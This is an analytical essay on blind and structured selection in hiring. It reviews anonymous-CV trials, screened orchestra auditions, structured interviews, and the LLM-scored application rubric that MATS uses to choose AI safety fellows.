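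In France, a 2006 law required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. The state employment agency instead tested the idea for ten months in 2009–10. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, 62% of invited firms agreed to take part. For each job, agency staff picked suitable candidates and randomly sent the firm either ordinary CVs or CVs without names, ages, addresses and similar details.

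The researchers counted people as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. Minority candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than other candidates' with ordinary CVs and 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports that minority candidates' chances of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results.

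Results from Gothenburg, Sweden, were more encouraging. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, studied 3,529 applicants for 109 municipal jobs. Two city districts chose interviewees from anonymous forms, while a third used ordinary applications.

Neither gender nor region of origin affected an applicant's chance of an interview where managers used the anonymous forms, but both did in the third district. Women were also more likely to get a job offer under the anonymous procedure, but non-Western applicants weren't. Managers may have discriminated at the interview instead, though Eurofound, an EU research agency, cautions that the data are too uncertain to establish this.

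The Gothenburg districts weren't assigned at random. The two that used the forms had volunteered, and personnel staff in the third thought anonymity would hinder their efforts to hire a more diverse workforce. Åslund and Nordström Skans adjusted in detail for qualifications, but managers in the three districts may have differed in other ways. In a survey after the trial, 60% of the managers who had used the procedure viewed it negatively and 24% positively.

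In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,100 Australian public servants to choose five of 16 invented candidates for a senior job. The researchers randomly gave reviewers CVs with a man's name, the same CVs with a woman's name, or versions with a number instead of a name.

Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV when it had a woman's name than when it had only a number, and 3.2% less likely when it had a man's name. Both effects are small. The average candidate had about a 31% chance of being shortlisted, so a woman's name would have raised that to about 32%.

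The advantage was largest for an Indigenous woman, whom reviewers were 22.2% more likely to shortlist when they could see her identity. This was the only statistically significant result for a minority candidate. But the reviewers knew they were taking part in an exercise, and may have been more careful about fairness than they would be when filling a real vacancy.

### Why anonymity sometimes hurt the people it was meant to help

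Hiding applicants' identities prevents reviewers from favouring a group as well as from discriminating against it. The French firms had volunteered for the trial, and many were probably already trying to interview more minority candidates, which anonymous CVs stopped them from doing. A compulsory scheme would also cover firms that discriminate, so it might increase the number of minority candidates interviewed.

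*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) offers a second explanation, which is that without names or addresses, firms could no longer make allowances for weaknesses in a minority candidate's CV. Gaps in employment, for example, were more common among minority applicants. A recruiter who knew that an applicant came from a deprived neighbourhood might overlook a gap that would count against a more advantaged applicant.

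The same thing could happen in AI safety. A reviewer might be impressed by an applicant who taught themselves to run experiments and whose university had no machine-learning department. But a reviewer who sees only the experiments may find them ordinary beside those of someone with a well-funded laboratory.

In a small trial described by IZA, a European research institution anonymised applications for postdoctoral jobs in economics. Women became less likely to get an interview, because the institution could no longer favour them to increase diversity. Reviewers also seemed to give different weight to publications when they didn't know who the applicants were. This trial is closer to AI safety hiring than the Gothenburg or French trials, since the jobs were for researchers.

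Anonymity is therefore most useful where reviewers are biased against the group in question. An AI safety employer could test its own reviewers for this bias by copying the Australian design. It could give them all the same set of past applications, show universities and employers to a random half of the reviewers, and compare the two groups' shortlists. If the shortlists are much the same, hiding these details would have little benefit.

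Blind review can also change who applies. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large online experiment in which people could apply for a technical coding task. When CVs hid gender and age, people who didn't fit the stereotype for the work were more likely to apply. An employer that compares only its shortlists would miss this benefit. In AI safety, a credible promise to hide applicants' universities from reviewers might encourage graduates of little-known ones to apply, though nobody seems to have tested this.

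### Auditions behind a screen

The best-known evidence for blind selection comes from American orchestras. In the 1970s and 1980s, most of them began holding some auditions behind a screen that hid the musician from the jury. Some orchestras also laid a carpet on the stage so that footsteps wouldn't reveal a candidate's sex.

For *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 people. Many had auditioned more than once, so the researchers could compare how the same musician did with and without a screen. This helps separate the effect of the screen from differences in talent.

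The screen helped women in some rounds and hurt them in others. In one version of the analysis, for auditions without a semifinal, it raised a woman's chance of passing the first round by about 14 percentage points relative to a man's. For auditions with a semifinal, the first-round estimate was also positive but too uncertain to rule out no effect. In the semifinals, the screen lowered a woman's relative chance by about 24 points. All three estimates have wide margins of error.

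The effect on hiring is even less certain. Completely blind auditions raised women's chances of winning the job by about 1.1 percentage points relative to men's, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Fewer than 3% of candidates won an audition, so a one-point increase would be large, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a decrease. A separate analysis of who joined 11 orchestras found that screens made a new member 7.5 percentage points more likely to be a woman, but this could also have been due to chance.

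The study's reputation rests on much stronger claims. In the 1997 version of *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse said the screen increased women's chances of passing certain preliminary rounds by 50% and their chances of winning the final round "by severalfold". In the abstract they published in 2000, they left out these figures and acknowledged large standard errors and a persistent effect in the opposite direction.

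Criticism of Goldin and Rouse's study grew in 2019, after Jonatan Pallesen published a detailed critique. The statistician Andrew Gelman said he couldn't work out how Goldin and Rouse had calculated the 50% figure, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019). Goldin replied that it came from looking only at cases involving the same people. Gelman also wrote, as quoted in Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019), that Pallesen's objections weren't new and that Goldin and Rouse had been "pretty clear about its limitations". The criticism shows that the evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that screens had no effect.

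Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, later studied Asian musicians in eight orchestras, identifying them by surname. After allowing for general trends, they estimated that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used screens. They had no records of who auditioned, so they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from fairer juries and how much from more Asian musicians applying. Each orchestra also had few Asian members, usually no more than five or six even in recent years.

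A screen protects only the people who play behind it. For one job at the Metropolitan Opera in 2014, 208 people sent in CVs and 67 played in the first live round, so about two thirds were no longer being considered before the screen could help them. Orchestras also often give the winner a trial period with the other players, which can't be anonymous.

An AI safety employer that marks work tests anonymously but uses ordinary CVs to choose who takes them would have the same problem. A screen works well at an audition because the jury can still hear the playing, which is most of what it needs to judge. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a work test such as Nanda's ten-hour task. The marker could judge the code and reasoning without knowing who wrote them, unless the applicant had built on a project the marker would recognise.

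### Does structure improve selection?

Reviewers can be inconsistent even when they are unbiased. One may care most about mathematics and another about writing, and the same reviewer may be stricter before lunch than after. Structured review is supposed to reduce this inconsistency.

Asking more people to score each candidate also helps. At the web-search conference, the correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.38. If four reviewers scored every paper, the standard formula predicts a correlation of about 0.71 between their average score and that of four other reviewers. But this takes four times as much reviewer time, which AI safety employers are already short of.

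Evidence for structured review usually comes from research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. In their 2022 review, Sackett and colleagues estimated a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Their estimates were 0.33 for work-sample tests, in which candidates do part of the job, and 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability.

Suppose an employer hires the top 5.7% of applicants on interview scores alone, the share to whom MATS made offers in summer 2026, and that scores follow a bell curve. If the interviews are structured, with a validity of 0.42, the people hired will perform on average about 0.84 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If they are unstructured, with a validity of 0.19, the advantage is about 0.38, less than half as large. Neither method comes close to identifying the best candidates reliably.

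Specialists disagree about how high these figures should be. Sackett and colleagues recommended against correcting most studies of existing staff for range restriction. Critics reply that existing staff are also a selected group, so uncorrected figures underestimate validity.

This dispute affects the estimated size of the benefit more than the choice between structured and unstructured interviews. If existing staff's scores were only 80% as spread out as applicants', for example, the correct figures would be about 0.50 for structured interviews and 0.24 for unstructured ones. The older estimates that Sackett and colleagues revised, 0.51 and 0.38, also favoured structured interviews, but by less.

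A bigger uncertainty is whether averages across many kinds of jobs apply to AI safety research. An employer can easily design a structured test of whether someone can debug a training run, but fixed criteria for research taste are harder to write, since an idea may be good for a reason the employer hadn't thought of.

### The case for unstructured interviews

Michelle Hutchinson, the hiring manager who favours calibrated references from mutual colleagues, also prefers unstructured interviews. She accepts that fixed questions make interviews equally difficult for everyone and force employers to decide in advance what they want to learn. But interviewers who stick to a script can't investigate an unexpected strength or weakness.

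Her model is the university admissions interview in philosophy, where the interviewer picks up an argument the applicant has made and keeps probing it to see how well they do philosophy. She also thinks employers usually have different doubts about different candidates. After the work test, an employer may be unsure of one person's judgement, but clear about another's judgement and unsure whether they can manage people. Asking both the same questions would waste some of each interview.

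One commenter on her post, who also hires, agreed with much of it but questioned what she meant by structure. Interviewers can ask everyone roughly the same questions, then follow up until they have learned enough. The commenter thought it was important to be able to compare candidates on specific qualities, not on their answers to identical questions.

This answers much of Hutchinson's objection. An interviewer could ask every research candidate to describe an experiment that failed, follow the conversation wherever it leads, then score each candidate on how they diagnosed the problem and what they tried next. The admissions interview could work the same way, since the tutors are all looking for the same ability.

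It doesn't fully answer her point about different doubts. If references have already settled whether a candidate can manage people, spending 20 minutes asking about it adds little. But an employer that asks questions only where it has doubts will tend to question strangers more closely than people it already knows, and might miss a weakness in someone with a good internal reference.

Although Hutchinson prefers interviews, she also uses structured work tests, even for jobs that depend on soft skills. At 80,000 Hours, candidates for the advising team did a test of about two hours, mostly on a call with a staff member discussing people they might advise. When she assessed a therapist for a grant, she talked through how the therapist would handle several typical problems.

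She also sometimes scores candidates' qualities and combines the numbers, but treats the result as a guide because she doesn't think a formula can capture everything an employer wants and nothing else. Advocates of scoring usually recommend following the resulting ranking exactly, because otherwise a reviewer who likes a candidate can always find a reason to overrule it.

### Practice at AI safety employers

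Many AI safety employers already use some structured review. METR, GovAI, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind all describe using standard tests or interviews in their hiring. Public accounts of blind review are harder to find, and no AI safety employer seems to have published a comparison of the candidates it chose with and without seeing their identifying details.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it must follow the Civil Service's recruitment rules, which require fair and open competition for most posts. For those posts, managers cannot simply appoint someone they know. The Civil Service has also introduced name-blind recruitment, but IZA lists it among the schemes that nobody has rigorously evaluated. Hiding applicants' names would do little to hide prestige if reviewers could still see that an applicant had worked at OpenAI.

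### One rubric at MATS

The most detailed public evidence on structured review in AI safety comes from MATS. Mentors' teams reviewed their own applicants for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0. MATS added partial central review for cohort 9.0, and for cohort 10.0 (summer 2026) it scored every applicant centrally before mentors saw any applications.

For the empirical track, the overall score in the language model's rubric is

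score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Half of the technical score comes from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. The research score also depends on how relevant an applicant's experience is to their chosen streams. The score counts in full if the experience is directly relevant, but the model multiplies it by 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and by 0.60 for experience in a distant one.

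That last adjustment could matter a great deal to career changers. An applicant with a research score of 2.5 would lose 0.5 points overall if their experience was in a distant field. The average score was 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached the last stage and 1.78 among most of those who didn't, so the loss could equal about three quarters of that gap. The adjustment may be justified, since a researcher from a distant field has more to learn in a 12-week programme, but it is a deliberate preference for people who have already worked on similar problems.

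MATS chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would have best predicted which of 480 last-stage applicants mentors ranked. Mentors ranked 65 of them. The bottom row of the table shows how often each set of weights would identify the ranked applicant in a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant.

| Quality | MATS's weights | Weights fitted to mentors' choices | Equal weights |
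|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% | 20% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% | 20% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% | 20% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% | 20% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Correct picks | 67.4% | 71.0% | 67.5% |

Giving all five qualities equal weight worked as well as the weights MATS had chosen. The fitted weights did only slightly better, and some of that advantage probably comes from MATS testing them on the same applicants it had used to calculate them. The choice of weights seems to matter less than whether the five scores measure the right things.

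MATS should not simply adopt the fitted weights either, because they reflect what mentors liked rather than who did good work. If mentors mildly preferred people from famous laboratories, the weights could build that preference into the rubric.

Mentors also look for different things. According to MATS, those in interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems care more about software engineering and soft skills. A single score is a compromise between these priorities, so selecting on it could exclude an excellent match for one stream. MATS is considering giving each group of streams its own advisory score.

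A rubric doesn't make a review blind. A language model given a full CV has access to the applicant's university and employers, just as a human reviewer would. The model also rates each skill as "Familiar", "Applied" or "Expert", and counts publications and leadership as evidence of expertise. Credentials can therefore still raise an applicant's score, though applicants can also show practical skill through projects.

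### How strict should the rubric be?

MATS wants to use the rubric more strictly in future. Its *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 last-stage empirical applicants into ten groups by score. According to the commentary, people in the lowest groups "essentially never get ranked", and the recommendation is to automatically reject anyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile.

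The figures don't support this. Mentors ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7% in the next, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. About 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in this analysis came from the lowest three tenths, so a cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed about a quarter of the people mentors wanted. At most eight of the 32 could be Neel Nanda's trainees who reached mentors despite failing the rubric.

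Mentors ranked about 29% of applicants who scored above the 40th percentile, compared with 14% of those who scored below it. This difference is a good reason for mentors to read high-scoring applications first, but not for MATS to discard the rest.

MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* also tested whether the program's language model could have predicted how well earlier fellows would do. The model sorted the skills of fellows from cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 into the three levels. The number of skills at each level explained 4.7% of the variation in mentor evaluations for cohort 8.0 and 6.4% for cohort 9.0, while human reviewers' scores explained 16.1% and 18.3%.

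The uncorrected figures understate the difference, because with only 86 and 59 fellows in the two cohorts, three columns of random numbers would explain about 3.5% and 5% of the variance. After the usual correction for this, the model's counts explain about 1% in each cohort, compared with about 12% for the human scores.

MATS rightly calls this comparison unfair to the new process, because it tested only the simple counts. MATS hadn't run the full rubric on the older applications. The result is still a reason not to assume that automated scoring is as good as human review just because both use fixed criteria. MATS has proposed running the full rubric on those applications, which could settle the matter.

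### Did fellows improve?

If central review selects better people, mentors should give later fellows higher scores. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares each cohort's average score from mentors.

| Cohort | Who reviewed applications | Fellows evaluated | Average score | Scored 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Mentors' teams | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | Mentors' teams | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
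| 8.0 | Mentors' teams | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | Mentors' teams, with partial central review | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS concludes that quality did not clearly jump after it introduced partial central review. But cohort 9.0 has the highest average and the largest share of high scores. Its average is 0.36 points above that of cohort 8.0, with a margin of error of about 0.28 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The increase over cohort 7.0 is only 0.18 points and could easily be due to chance.

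We can't tell whether the new review process caused the improvement. The applicants and mentors also changed between cohorts, and one or two generous mentors could raise the average score. Mentors may judge fellows against others they have recently supervised, in which case average scores would stay much the same even if every fellow got better.

No one has yet published this test for the fully central process. When MATS did its analysis in May 2026, the summer cohort had just started and had no mentor evaluations. Mentors should have been able to assess the fellows since then. Their evaluations could show whether fellows with higher rubric scores did better work, although range restriction would again make the rubric look less useful than it is.

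A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested getting around that problem by letting a small random share of rejected candidates through to the next stage. MATS could have done this with the 1,187 people it eliminated before mentors saw their applications. If it had advanced 60 of them at random and mentors had ranked none, it could have been fairly confident that mentors would have ranked fewer than 5% of the whole group, or about 59 people. Advancing 180 with the same result would have reduced that limit to about 20. The mentors would have had to judge these applicants without knowing they had failed the rubric.
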